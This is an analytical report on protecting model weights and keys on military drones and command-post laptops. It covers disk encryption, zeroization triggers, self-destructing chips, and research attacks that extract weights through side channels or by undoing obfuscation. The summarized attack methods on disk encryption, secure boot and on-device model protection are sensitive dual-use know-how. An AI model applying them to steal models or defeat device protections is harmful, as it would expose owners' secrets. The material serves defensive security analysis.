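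Curtiss-Wright's *Securing Military Unmanned Vehicles*, a paper from a company that sells such equipment, proposes a high value product for the radio links and the commercial layers for the disk on the same vehicle. That division is sensible, but it doesn't solve the start-up problem. Two layers guard against a flaw in one product, but they add much less protection if the same chip unlocks both whenever someone switches on the drone.

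### What a drone builder has to switch on

A cheap drone is more likely to use a commercial module, such as the Jetson Orin that Ukraine found in the Molniya. How well the module protects its data depends largely on the integrator, the company that builds it into the drone.

NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* describes a version of the chip-held key. The integrator installs a master secret in the module. At start-up, a small program combines that secret with the chip's identification number to make a device-specific key, then combines this key with the disk's identification number to make a passphrase. The passphrase unlocks the data key without anyone having to type it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the device. Once the disk is open, the start-up software signals the program to stop issuing passphrases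 until the next restart. NVIDIA calls this step "crucial" because malicious software could otherwise request the passphrase too.

A captor can read the two identification numbers, so the protection comes from the master secret. If an integrator saves work by putting the same secret in every drone, a laboratory that extracts it from one could calculate the passphrases of all the others. NVIDIA supplies sample keys for testing and warns integrators not to use them as given. Anyone can download these keys, so they would not protect the disk.

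The integrator also has to turn the encryption on. In the 2026 edition of NVIDIA's manual, *Encrypting the Rootfs* still has the integrator set an option and supply a key when installing the software. The integrator has to set up secure boot separately, and the manual has chapters on preparing keys, burning fuses in the chip and signing the software. The part of the disk holding the core of the operating system and the start-up scripts stays unencrypted, because the module has to read it before it can unlock anything. Without secure boot, a captor could alter those files to make the drone unlock the disk.

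Two other features help against a captor who has time. NVIDIA's *Jetson Linux 35.2.1* added memory encryption for the Orin, which makes it harder to read keys out of the memory chips. For Thor, the newer generation of modules, NVIDIA also lists rollback protection, meant to stop anyone from installing older software that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

NVIDIA's disk encryption may not meet the NSA's requirement for classified data, which is AES with a 256-bit key. NVIDIA says its disk key is 256 bits long, but the XTS encryption mode it uses splits the key into two halves. If 256 bits is the total length, the encryption is only as strong as AES with a 128-bit key, though a key of that length is still too long to guess.

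According to the manual, the encryption protects a disk that someone removes from the device, but it does not protect against someone who has stolen a login or found a security hole in a running program.

### How researchers have got around disk encryption

In all the well-known failures of disk encryption, researchers got around AES rather than breaking it. They found the key in memory, found that the key didn't protect what it was supposed to, or ran their own software before the disk was locked down.

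*Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) showed that computer memory at room temperature keeps its contents for seconds or longer after the power goes off, which is longer than most people had assumed. When the researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C, fewer than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes. They recovered the disk keys of several popular encryption programs from memory, including the one built into Windows. This attack is harder on a modern module with soldered and encrypted memory, but keys held only in volatile memory still need care because they may remain there briefly after the power goes off.

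The drive failure is a basic design error. In *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel examined popular Crucial and Samsung solid-state drives that do their own encryption. On several of them, the drive's internal software only checked the password against a stored one before unlocking, and the password was not used to encrypt the data key. Meijer and van Gastel changed that software and read the data without the password. Many Windows users were exposed without knowing it, because Windows relied by default on the drive's own encryption when available. Microsoft later changed the default. A second, independent layer of encryption would have protected these disks, which supports the NSA's approach.

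Flaws in secure boot are more recent. In February 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that someone with physical access to a Jetson AGX Orin could load untrusted code through its recovery mode. In 2026, it disclosed more flaws in the Jetson's start-up software. One let a person with physical access insert commands into the start-up process. Another left the passphrase program responding to requests after the disk was unlocked, which the manual warns against.

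Command-post laptops have had similar trouble. The security company Binarly reported in June 2025 that a firmware update tool for rugged tablets could turn off secure boot on most PCs, because Microsoft had signed it and PCs trust Microsoft's signature. Microsoft found 13 more signed programs with the same problem and blocked all 14 in an update. A laptop that spends months on a poorly connected network may not have received it.

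NVIDIA and Microsoft have fixed these flaws, so they pose little risk to equipment that is kept up to date. But a captured drone keeps the software it had on the day it was lost, and the captor can store the drone until someone publishes a flaw in that version.

### Keeping the disk and waiting

A captor can also keep an encrypted disk in case better ways to break the encryption are found. Intelligence services are widely thought to do this with encrypted traffic, in the hope that a quantum computer will one day decrypt it.

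The wait to decrypt captured data may be shorter than most people expected. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased AI models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and reported that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

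Outsiders can't yet say which devices this affects, but the weaknesses are probably in public-key methods, because the remedy, the post-quantum standards, replaces those methods and leaves AES unchanged. Weaknesses would also be less surprising there. A public-key method depends on a mathematical problem with a lot of structure, such as factoring a large number, and a discovery about that structure can make the problem much easier. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for AES. Even a quantum computer running the best known search method would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key.

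If so, the disk encryption remains secure, and the risk depends on how the owner wrapped the data key. Wrapping it with a password or a secret in a chip, as on the Jetson, involves no public-key method. A drone that receives its disk key over a radio link may well use one, and an enemy who recorded the exchange could try to decrypt it later. A drone that wraps the keys of its recordings with its base's public key also uses one. That design gives excellent protection against a captor in 2026, but someone who keeps the disk could open the recordings once the public-key method is broken.

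Secure boot has a related weakness because it relies on public-key signatures. An enemy who learned to forge the owner's signature could write software that the drone would accept as genuine. The chip would then release the disk key to that software, and the enemy could decrypt the disk without breaking AES.

The NSA had started to adapt its commercial program before the December announcement. In March 2026 it added post-quantum algorithms to its packages for data sent over networks as "objective" requirements, which are preferred but not yet mandatory. The NSA also allows agencies to protect against quantum computers with symmetric keys shared in advance. These keys avoid public-key mathematics, but someone has to deliver them to every device, and a captured device may still contain its copy.

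Keeping a captured disk in the hope that quantum computers will eventually break its encryption is worthwhile only if the data stays valuable for years, such as the names of informants on a command post's disk. Owners can protect such files by switching to post-quantum encryption now, but this won't protect a disk the enemy already has.

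## How does zeroization work, and what should trigger it?

An enemy who captures a device with an encrypted disk can look for the key elsewhere on the device. Zeroization prevents this by erasing the key before the enemy can find it. Erasing the key takes almost no time, but designing a trigger that responds to every capture and not to a rough landing is much harder.

### Zeroization and sanitization

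In 2022, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) defined zeroizing narrowly, as "to remove or eliminate the key from cryptographic equipment or a fill device". This definition appears under *zeroize* in the online glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. A fill device is a portable loader that soldiers use to carry keys. The committee's 2015 definition, listed under *destroy* in the same glossary, also covered stored data of any kind. That earlier definition came from the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, the current federal standard for encryption equipment. Engineers often still use the word in this wider sense, which includes erasing model weights.

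Sanitization means making the data on a storage device unrecoverable. The public draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines three grades. "Clear" stops someone who reads the device through its ordinary connections. "Purge" also stops a laboratory with the best available equipment, and usually leaves the device usable. "Destroy" stops the same laboratory but ruins the device. A captured drone may well end up in a state laboratory, so clearing its storage isn't enough.

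The final version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. For most techniques, it refers users to an industry standard or NSA specifications (NIST, 2025), but it keeps its own guidance on cryptographic erase.

### Erasing a terabyte or a key

The obvious way to erase data is to overwrite it with zeros or random numbers. A fast drive that writes two gigabytes a second needs more than eight minutes to overwrite one terabyte. On a slow drive, overwriting half a terabyte takes about 1.2 hours, according to *From Cyber Threat to Data Shield* (2025). A downed drone may not have enough time or battery power to finish.

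Cryptographic erase destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. The same fast drive could in principle overwrite a 32-byte key in 16 billionths of a second. A real device needs longer to process the command, but NIST expects the whole operation to take a fraction of a second, however much data the key protects.

Overwriting only the model should take one second for a two-gigabyte file, but it doesn't erase the model right away. Drones and laptops store their data in flash memory, which can't change data in place. It writes data in small pages and can erase only large blocks of pages. When a program overwrites a file, the drive puts the new version on empty pages and marks the old pages as out of date. The old version stays in the chips until the drive needs the space.

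*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) measured how much data remains on these drives after erasure. The researchers wrote 1,000 small files to a drive, took it apart and read the chips with equipment that cost $1,000 to build. They found up to 16 old copies of some files. They also tried 13 methods of erasing single files, including US Army and Air Force standards. All of them failed on solid-state drives, leaving between 4 and 75 percent of the files' contents. The drives' built-in commands for erasing everything did better, but only four of the seven drives the researchers could check erased reliably, and one reported success while all its data remained intact.

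Manufacturers have improved their erase commands since then, but NIST warned in 2025 that overwriting can miss parts of a flash drive. Cryptographic erase avoids this problem because the leftover copies are encrypted too. It works only if the owner turned on encryption before storing anything sensitive, and NIST advises against relying on it otherwise.

The device also has to erase every copy of the key. Flash memory may keep old copies, so designers prefer to store the key in a small separate memory that the device can reliably clear. Copies outside the device matter too. A laptop's recovery key is safe at a distant headquarters, but a copy on paper in the same tent could be captured along with the laptop.

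While the model is running, the disk's data key and the decrypted weights are in working memory. If the device erases only the stored key, a captor who can read working memory can still get the weights. The device should first erase the stored key, then overwrite the key and the weights in working memory, and then cut the power. Working memory can be written at tens of gigabytes a second, so overwriting a two-gigabyte model takes well under a second.

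Physically damaging a device does not always destroy its data. NIST warns that a laboratory may recover data from a drive that someone has bent, cut or shot through. In *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026) examined the airbag controller of a van after an accident. An electrical surge had blown visible holes in the controller's memory chip and processor, with local temperatures above 3,000 °C. The damage came within a few hundred micrometers of the stored data, but they recovered every bit by imaging the electrical charge in the memory cells.

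That chip held only 16 kilobytes, and its cells are much larger than those of modern flash, so the result doesn't show that anyone could recover a model this way. But 16 kilobytes can hold 512 keys of 32 bytes each, so an owner can't assume that a crash or a burned circuit board has destroyed the keys.

### What can start the erasure

| Trigger | How it can miss a capture | How it can fire by mistake |
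| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's button | The operator is dead, has fled or is far away | Someone panics or presses the wrong button |
| Remote command | Jamming, water or a metal box blocks the signal | The operator gives up on a drone that could have come home, or an enemy forges the command |
| Loss of link | The enemy gets into the device before the allowed silence is over | Jamming, a hill or a broken antenna cuts the link |
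| Timer | The enemy gets into the device before time runs out | The mission takes longer than planned |
| Leaving a set area | The drone comes down inside the area, or false GPS signals place it there | Wind carries the drone out, or false GPS signals place it outside |
| Impact | The drone lands softly, in a net or in water | The drone lands hard, or a soldier drops it |
| Opened case | The captor uses an external port or drills past the sensor | A mechanic opens the case, or vibration trips the switch |
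| Failing power | The captor connects a fresh battery, or power fails before the erasure finishes | A cold battery or loose connector causes a voltage drop |

Loss of link is a poor trigger for a drone that carries its model so that it can work under jamming. If the drone erased its model whenever it lost contact, the enemy could disable every such drone within range of a jammer without capturing any. Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026) promotes drones that neutralize their data "the moment they lose contact or detect tampering". The company is marketing its products, and the paper's summary doesn't explain how such a drone would cope with jamming.

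A timer suits a one-way attack drone much better. If its battery lasts 40 minutes, a drone that still has its keys after an hour is almost certainly lost. The timer needs no operator, and jamming can't set it off. If the keys are in volatile memory, a captor who disconnects the battery to stop the timer erases them anyway. The timer fails only against a captor who starts work on the drone within the hour. It's less suitable for a reusable underwater drone, which may return late for ordinary reasons.

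A remote wipe command lets a person judge whether the drone is really lost, as the Americans did when they wiped an MQ-9 over the Black Sea. But the drone must have power and a working receiver to get the command. It must also verify that the command came from its owner, because otherwise an enemy who learned to imitate the command could wipe the fleet.

### Why a tamper sensor needs its own power

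A captor can disconnect the main battery before opening the case, which would disable any tamper sensor that runs on it. The tamper circuit therefore needs its own small battery and enough stored energy to finish the erasure. Designers often use the same battery to keep the key in volatile memory, so disconnecting that battery also erases the key. A drone will also lose its key if it sits in a warehouse until this battery runs down.

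AMD's guide *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) summarizes the four security levels of FIPS 140-3. A Level 2 device only has to show signs of tampering afterwards, which doesn't help an owner who never gets it back. A Level 3 device must detect when someone opens a cover or door and immediately erase its unprotected secrets. At Level 4, the detection must cover the whole enclosure.

The cheapest tamper sensor is a switch under the lid. A more thorough one is a mesh of fine wires that surrounds the electronics and breaks if someone drills through it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) finds that simple switches are too weak against skilled attackers and that more elaborate enclosures are expensive and inflexible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests spreading many independent sensors around a device, so that an attacker can't defeat them all by disabling one.

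Another approach needs no battery while the device is off. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between the wires of a mesh, and a circuit can measure these at start-up and calculate a key from them. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function (PUF). In the enclosures that *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes, drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring the idea as a way to do without the battery. But heat and damp also change the measurements, so the design has to tolerate those changes while still detecting drilling. Once the device is running, the key is in memory again and needs other protection.

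In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) measured how much normal operation can interfere with a tamper sensor. They put two antennas in a desktop computer's case and watched for changes in the radio signal between them. A robot then pushed a needle 0.3 millimeters thick through 250 holes in the lid. With the computer's fan off, the sensor missed 24 percent of the insertions and raised no false alarms. With the fan on, it raised a false alarm in 83 percent of measurements. Making the sensor less sensitive could eliminate these false alarms, but it then missed 77 percent of the insertions.

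They largely solved the problem by tuning a panel of adjustable reflectors to cancel the fan's effect. With the fan running, the sensor then missed 23 percent of the needles, again without false alarms. A drone shakes far more than a desktop computer, and nobody has shown that the tuning would work in flight.

Those error rates are for a single measurement, but a sensor in a drone would measure continuously. If it checked once a second during a one-hour flight, it would make 3,600 checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the flight to 1 percent, it could raise a false alarm only about once in 360,000 checks, assuming the errors were independent.

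### Weighing false alarms against missed captures

Suppose a unit flies 1,000 drone sorties and the trigger fires by mistake on 1 percent of them, wiping about 10 working drones. If the enemy captures the drone on 5 percent of sorties and the trigger misses one capture in ten, 5 of the 50 captured drones still have their secrets on board. Encryption may still protect those secrets, but the captor can start trying to extract them.

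Suppose the designer adds a second trigger with the same error rates, and that the two triggers err independently. The designer can set the drone to erase its secrets when either trigger fires or only when both do.

| When the drone erases its secrets | Working drones wiped | Captured drones left exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The single trigger fires | 10 | 5 |
| Either of two triggers fires | 20 | 0.5 |
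| Both triggers fire | 0.1 | 9.5 |

Requiring both triggers almost eliminates accidental wipes but nearly doubles the number of exposed drones. Letting either trigger start a wipe erases 10 more working drones than the single trigger does and protects 4.5 more captured ones. That is worthwhile if exposing a drone does more than about twice as much harm as wiping one by mistake. Real triggers will do worse than these figures suggest, because a crash that cuts the power may disable both.

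The calculation also counts each exposed drone as a separate loss, which is wrong for model weights. If all the drones carry the same model, the enemy needs only one of them. Even with the either-trigger rule, which misses one capture in a hundred, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the 50 captured drones is exposed. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, the triggers could miss no more than one capture in about 475. Zeroization is therefore much better at protecting what is unique to one drone, such as its route or credentials, than a model the whole fleet shares.

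Designers can also reduce the harm from false alarms by having the trigger erase only the targeting model's key, so that the drone can still fly home. They can then make the trigger more sensitive.

### Emergency destruction in a command post

The staff of a command post can usually see or hear the enemy coming, so they don't need sensors, but they have to decide when to start destroying their equipment. If the commander gives the order too early, the unit loses its computers in a battle it might have won, but waiting too long may leave everything to the enemy.

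US military plans for cryptographic material usually split destruction into two stages. In the first, called precautionary destruction, the unit destroys what it doesn't need for the current fight, such as used keys, keys for future dates and spare documents. Used keys are destroyed early because the unit no longer needs them, but an enemy could use them to decrypt recorded messages. The unit destroys the rest only when capture looks likely.

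Encryption makes the second stage much faster. Suppose a command post has 20 laptops with a terabyte of storage each. If erasing the keys takes ten seconds per laptop, one person can finish in under four minutes. A sensible order would start with the computers that hold informants' names, since the names stay sensitive for years. The radios would come last, because the staff may need to call for help and can erase a radio's keys in seconds. Other people should start destroying the paper documents at once, as this takes the longest. Smashing the laptops is worthwhile only if there is time left over.

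People carry out such plans badly if they have never practiced them, and the EP-3E's crew had hardly practiced at all. According to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, Navy investigators found no fault with the crew, noting that they were probably still in shock and had very little time. The crew also started destroying material before their procedures required it. The investigators recommended making drills a regular part of training, and the harsher verdict of the secret damage assessment strengthens the case for them. A button that erases every disk in the room would help too, but only if the staff have used it in an exercise and trust that they can restore the computers afterwards.

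### Electronics that destroy themselves

In January 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a program to develop electronics that vanish on command. DARPA's *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013) explained that cheap electronics were scattered across battlefields, where an enemy could pick them up and study them. The best-known result was a chip that the Xerox research center PARC demonstrated in 2015, built on the toughened glass used for phone screens. A small heater stressed the glass until it shattered into thousands of pieces, within ten seconds according to IBTimes UK's *A computer chip that self-destructs in seconds*. Fortune (2015) reported that DARPA had set aside about $18 million for the program and that the chip could hold cryptographic keys.

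In 2025 the Taiwanese company TEAMGROUP introduced a commercial solid-state drive with a destruct button. According to NextGen Defense, a short press erases the data, and holding the button for five to ten seconds sends a high voltage through the flash chips. An external trigger can do the same. If the power fails during the erasure, the drive resumes erasing when power returns, but a captor could prevent that by removing the chips and reading them separately. The drive comes in sizes up to two terabytes, and BetaNews expected it to be expensive because the company had not published a price (*In five seconds, this SSD will self-destruct*, 2025). Skorobogatov and Vertal recovered data from a burned chip, so a buyer should ask whether a laboratory has tried to read this drive's chips after the surge.

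Stronger methods are also more dangerous. *Nanoenergetic Materials*, a review of very fine fuels that burn extremely fast, describes coatings that a hot wire can ignite to destroy a chip within a second. They release a lot of heat and gas, probably close to the drone's lithium battery. An army would have to store and transport such drones as a fire hazard, and a false alarm could injure a mechanic. The coating adds less risk to an attack drone, which already carries explosives. Warheads failed on some of the Russian drones that Ukraine recovered, and a separate charge on the computer could still work in such cases.

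The safest recent design destroys only the source of a key. At a 2024 chip conference, a University of Vermont team working with the chipmaker Marvell presented a circuit that makes its key from tiny differences between its transistors, according to Columbia University's *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes*. On command, the circuit destroys its key source by wearing out the wiring and breaking down the insulation. The researchers told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that a code or tampering with the case could trigger this. If the key encrypts the model, destroying the key source protects the weights as effectively as shattering the chip would, without fire or flying glass. The trigger must still work, and the device must also clear its working memory.

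### What erasure can't undo

Zeroization cannot protect data that the captor has already copied, and it does not erase copies stored elsewhere. If the enemy took a model's weights from one drone in March, erasing the weights on another in April keeps them secret only if the owner has changed the model since.

Zeroization also cannot hide a device's physical design. Iran could copy the RQ-170's shape regardless of what was left in the drone's memory. A captor can still photograph the circuit boards, test the cameras and read the part numbers on the chips.

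The owner may also never find out whether the erasure worked. Wei and colleagues pointed out that even someone who takes a drive apart can't verify a cryptographic erase, because the encrypted data looks the same before and after. A drone could send a signed confirmation just before erasing its credentials, but a drone that has crashed or is being jammed probably won't be able to deliver it. Even if the confirmation arrives, it proves only that the software ran. The owner should still cancel the drone's credentials and replace any keys it shared with other devices.

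## Can weights be taken from a device whose storage is locked?

If a captured drone unlocks its own disk, the captor can switch it on and let the model run, but he still can't open the files. However, the processor needs the decrypted weights for every image, and the captor has physical access to the hardware. He could try to work out the weights from the chip's power consumption and the signals it emits, or attack the memory that holds them. Researchers have tried both in laboratories.

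### What a working chip gives away

A chip uses slightly more power when more of its bits change between 0 and 1, and its electromagnetic emissions vary in the same way. Engineers call these leaks side channels because the information escapes through power use, emissions or timing rather than the chip's normal outputs. Researchers have used them since the 1990s to recover cryptographic keys, at first from smart cards.

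An analyst infers the secret by guessing a small part of it, predicting how the power use would vary if the guess were right, and checking the prediction against the measurements. Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight, and its power use rises with the number of 1s in the binary result. For the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, a weight of 3 gives results with 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones, while a weight of 5 gives 2, 4, 3 and 3. If the measured power is low, low, high and medium, the weight is more likely to be 3. In a real chip, thousands of other operations happen at the same time and add noise that hides the signal, so the analyst has to compare many runs. The recording of one run is called a trace, and researchers usually measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of traces it takes.

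Side-channel attacks work very well on encryption keys. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values. Trying whole keys could take 2^128 attempts, but side channels let the analyst test each byte separately, which takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. A model's weights also enter the calculation one or a few at a time, as the processor adds up a long series of products, so attacking them the same way seemed natural.

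### Weights from a Jetson

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues tried to extract weights from two of Nvidia's small AI computers, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The Orin Nano belongs to the same family as the module that Ukraine found in the Molniya drone. They assumed an attacker who holds the device and knows the model's structure and inputs, but has found no flaw in the software. The team ran a version of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, and recorded the board's electromagnetic emissions. To learn which moments of a recording to analyze, they studied an identical board, which a captor could buy, and whose weights they could set themselves.

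Both computers leaked weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record and align the traces | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

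EfficientNet has about five million weights. Recovering them all at six minutes each would take one machine 57 years, or a thousand machines about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues concluded that a full extraction was beyond their resources but within a state's.

That estimate assumes that the deeper layers leak as readily as the first two. There is reason to doubt this, because the Orin Nano handles four 8-bit weights in a single step. After the first layer, the analyst generally has to guess all four together, which means about four billion combinations instead of 256. The team avoided this in a separate test on a single-layer network by setting some of the inputs to zero, but had not shown that anyone could control the inputs of deep layers so precisely.

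Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices, which is impossible once an enemy has captured the drone. Metal shielding, added noise or a random order of multiplication would make the measurements harder to use, but shielding adds weight, and some of the stronger countermeasures slow the model down.

### Why a model is harder to extract than a key

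Three members of the BarraCUDA team later helped test the method's limits. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who sees exactly how many bits change at each step, without noise. If this attacker fails, a real one would fail even with better antennas.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES key | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
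| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the figures for the three image classifiers are for the easier task of making a copy that classifies images as accurately as the original. 150,000 perfect traces were not enough to recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 in computing.

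One reason is rounding. Most models use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of digits along with the position of the point. Suppose a processor keeps four digits and its running total is 1,234. Whether it adds 0.3 or 0.4, the total is still 1,234, so no measurement of the total can distinguish the two. Qaiss and colleagues compared each true weight with the nearest other number the format can store. When the weight came second in a sum, both values gave the same total for about half of the inputs, and toward the end of a long sum, they did so for nearly all inputs. Ciphers don't have this problem because they work with whole numbers or single bits, and their designers make sure that a small change in the key changes the result completely.

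The other reason is that data becomes less varied as it passes through a model. A classifier reduces a photograph to a single answer, such as "truck", and discards most of the other information on the way. Some of the values that reach the deep layers are almost always zero. An analyst needs varied inputs to tell one guess from another, so each further layer requires more traces. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, but the third took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Many models in use now are much deeper than ResNet-18, which has 21 layers and is more than ten years old.

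### An approximate copy

An enemy doesn't need every digit of every weight, because the rounding that hides a weight's exact value also makes small errors in it mostly harmless. When the team changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the effect on the running total disappeared within a few more additions in over 80 percent of cases. Many layers also replace negative numbers with zero, which removes any error in them. A weight whose input is always zero can't be recovered, but it never affects the result.

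Even an incomplete extraction can help an attacker, who can keep the recovered layers and train the rest. Qaiss and colleagues found that this took much less training data than starting from scratch. A partial copy was also better than an independently trained model for making images that fool the original.

These results all assumed perfect measurements. With a little simulated noise, the eight-layer network took 200,000 traces instead of 5,000, and with four times as much noise, 800,000 were too few. To find a realistic noise level, the team simulated the BarraCUDA experiment and raised the noise until their success rate roughly matched the published one. That level was more than fifty times the one at which 800,000 traces had been too few.

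They also found that the original experiment had made the attack easier in two ways. Its target had random weights, and the attack used the true values of the earlier weights when recovering each new one, so mistakes couldn't accumulate. Without these advantages, on a trained EfficientNet at the realistic noise level, 12.24 million traces gave the right value for only 33.9 percent of the weights in the first layer and 1.74 percent in the second.

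Jetson computers leak, but nobody has shown that a captor could use the leak to copy a whole trained model. The main gap in the evidence is for models that use 8-bit integers, which drone builders often choose because they make a model smaller and faster. Integers avoid the rounding problem, and Horvath and colleagues needed about 300,000 traces for a typical weight on the Orin Nano, compared with millions on the older board. Qaiss and colleagues suspected that integer models might be easier to attack but left the question open.

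The captor of a locked drone would face another difficulty that neither team did, because he must know the exact numbers that enter the model and can't get them by holding a photograph up to the camera.

For a laboratory with good measuring equipment, the disk key is a far better target than the weights. The key is 32 bytes long, the same method can be used on it, and it unlocks an exact copy of the model. Real measurements are noisy and some chips have countermeasures, so recovering the key would take many more than ten traces, but it would still be much less work than recovering millions of weights one by one.

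### Protected hardware and its small memory

On a Jetson, the program that computes the disk passphrase runs in a trusted execution environment, which should protect its secrets even from someone who controls the operating system. Arm's version, TrustZone, is common in phones and small computers, and Intel's, SGX, is in servers and some older laptops. The environment can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that a genuine chip is running the expected software. The owner can wait for it before sending the model's key.

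The protected memory on a phone or laptop is usually too small for a large model, so to run the whole model there, the computer has to move it in and out in pieces, encrypting and decrypting as it goes. The protected code also can't use the graphics processor that makes the model fast. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a laptop with SGX. Its figures imply that image classifiers ran very roughly 20 to 40 times slower inside the protected environment than on the unprotected graphics processor. The language models tested didn't fit at all.

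Designers therefore began to protect only part of the model. Some protected the first layers, others the middle or last ones. A design called NNSplitter hides 0.002 percent of the weights, chosen so that the model fails without them.

The exposed part turned out to be worth almost as much as the whole, because an attacker who has most of a trained model needs to retrain only the missing part. He can often tell where that part is. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes one sign of it. A trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and substituted weights show up as clumps.

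One study compared several protections by the accuracy of the copy an attacker could make. The baseline was a copy trained only on the protected model's answers, which requires no access to the weights. Copies of an unprotected model were 2.6 times as accurate as the baseline. A design that hid the largest weights reduced this ratio only to 2.44. Soter and ShadowNet, two designs that disguised all the weights, did little better, reducing it to 2.25 and 1.95.

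The attacker in these tests had up to a tenth of the original training data. Military training sets are secret, but a captor could collect similar data itself. For example, a model that finds Russian tanks was trained on pictures of Russian tanks, and Russia can take many such pictures of its own.

### Disguising the weights

Soter and ShadowNet are among the designs that try to use the fast graphics processor without trusting it. The protected environment disguises the weights and sends them to the graphics processor, which multiplies the data by the disguised weights. The protected environment then corrects the result.

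Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why a good disguise is hard to find. A layer multiplies its input, a matrix X, by its weights, a matrix W, to get XW. The environment could hide W very well by adding a matrix R of random numbers to it. The graphics processor would return X(W + R), and the environment would subtract XR to get XW. But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the environment would save no work by using the graphics processor. Designers therefore have to choose disguises that take little computation to undo, such as shuffling the columns of W, multiplying each column by a secret number, or adding a matrix with a very simple pattern.

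Disguises that require little computation leave much of the weight matrix W intact. For example, multiplying a column containing 3 and 4 by a secret factor of 2 gives 6 and 8, which doubles the column's length but keeps its direction. Shuffling the columns changes their positions but not their values. Developers usually make a specialized model by adjusting a public one, which changes most of the columns' directions only slightly. An attacker can therefore compare the disguised columns with those of the public model to work out their original order.

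Newer designs tried to prevent this comparison. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses for AI on mobile devices, a 2025 design called ArrowCloak increased the distance between the disguised and original directions more than 900-fold. Correcting the results took about 41 percent of its running time. A year later, Zhou and colleagues showed that seven designs drew on the same four basic disguises. ArrowCloak combined three of them, and the other six designs used one each. The team then built a single attack designed for any combination of the four, and it produced close copies of models protected by ArrowCloak and two other designs from 2025. Some designs change the disguise every few runs as a precaution, but this gave the attack several versions of the same weights to compare.

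The attack requires the public model that the developers started from. Many military developers start from public models, as Russian ones do with Llama and Qwen, and a captor can often identify which model they used. Disguise would work better for a model trained from scratch. Zhou and colleagues also proposed two stronger disguises that resisted their attack, but they tested only the attack's original form and don't claim that the disguises are secure in general.

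### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet, the design by Mao and colleagues, disguises the entire model once, before it is needed. It multiplies each layer's weights by random matrices on both sides, which mixes the rows as well as the columns. The disguise on each layer's output matches the one built into the next layer's weights, so data can pass through the whole model without correction. If the first layer's weights W₁ become W₁Q and the next layer's W₂ become Q⁻¹W₂, then Q and Q⁻¹ cancel when multiplied. The steps between layers aren't simple multiplications, and the extra work they need accounts for most of the overhead. The protected environment handles only the input and the final answer.

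On the laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model. This slowdown is acceptable for a chatbot in a command post but may be too great for a drone. In the simulated flights by Sodre and colleagues, even Amulet's smallest slowdown would have raised the 11-billion-weight model's best response time from 3.3 seconds to more than 9, over the 5-second limit. A small object detector that normally finishes in a hundredth of a second could easily be fast enough even with this slowdown.

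Zheng and colleagues come from China's National University of Defense Technology, which trains officers and engineers for the Chinese military. Their method, for image models built from small filters, splits each filter into a part that several filters share and a remainder, then adds decoy filters and shuffles everything. Only the protected environment holds the information needed to put the results back together. In their speed test, the protected model processed images at about 71 percent of the rate of their baseline system, while an earlier design ran at 56 percent.

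Their evidence is thinner than Amulet's. The speed table covers only one old network, AlexNet, and the 16 percent saving in the abstract appears next to a reminder to insert the real number. Their best security result, that attackers' copies were only 0.56 times as accurate as the baseline copy trained on the model's answers, also needs correcting. An attacker can ignore the disguised weights and train a copy on the answers alone, so no disguise can really push that ratio below 1.

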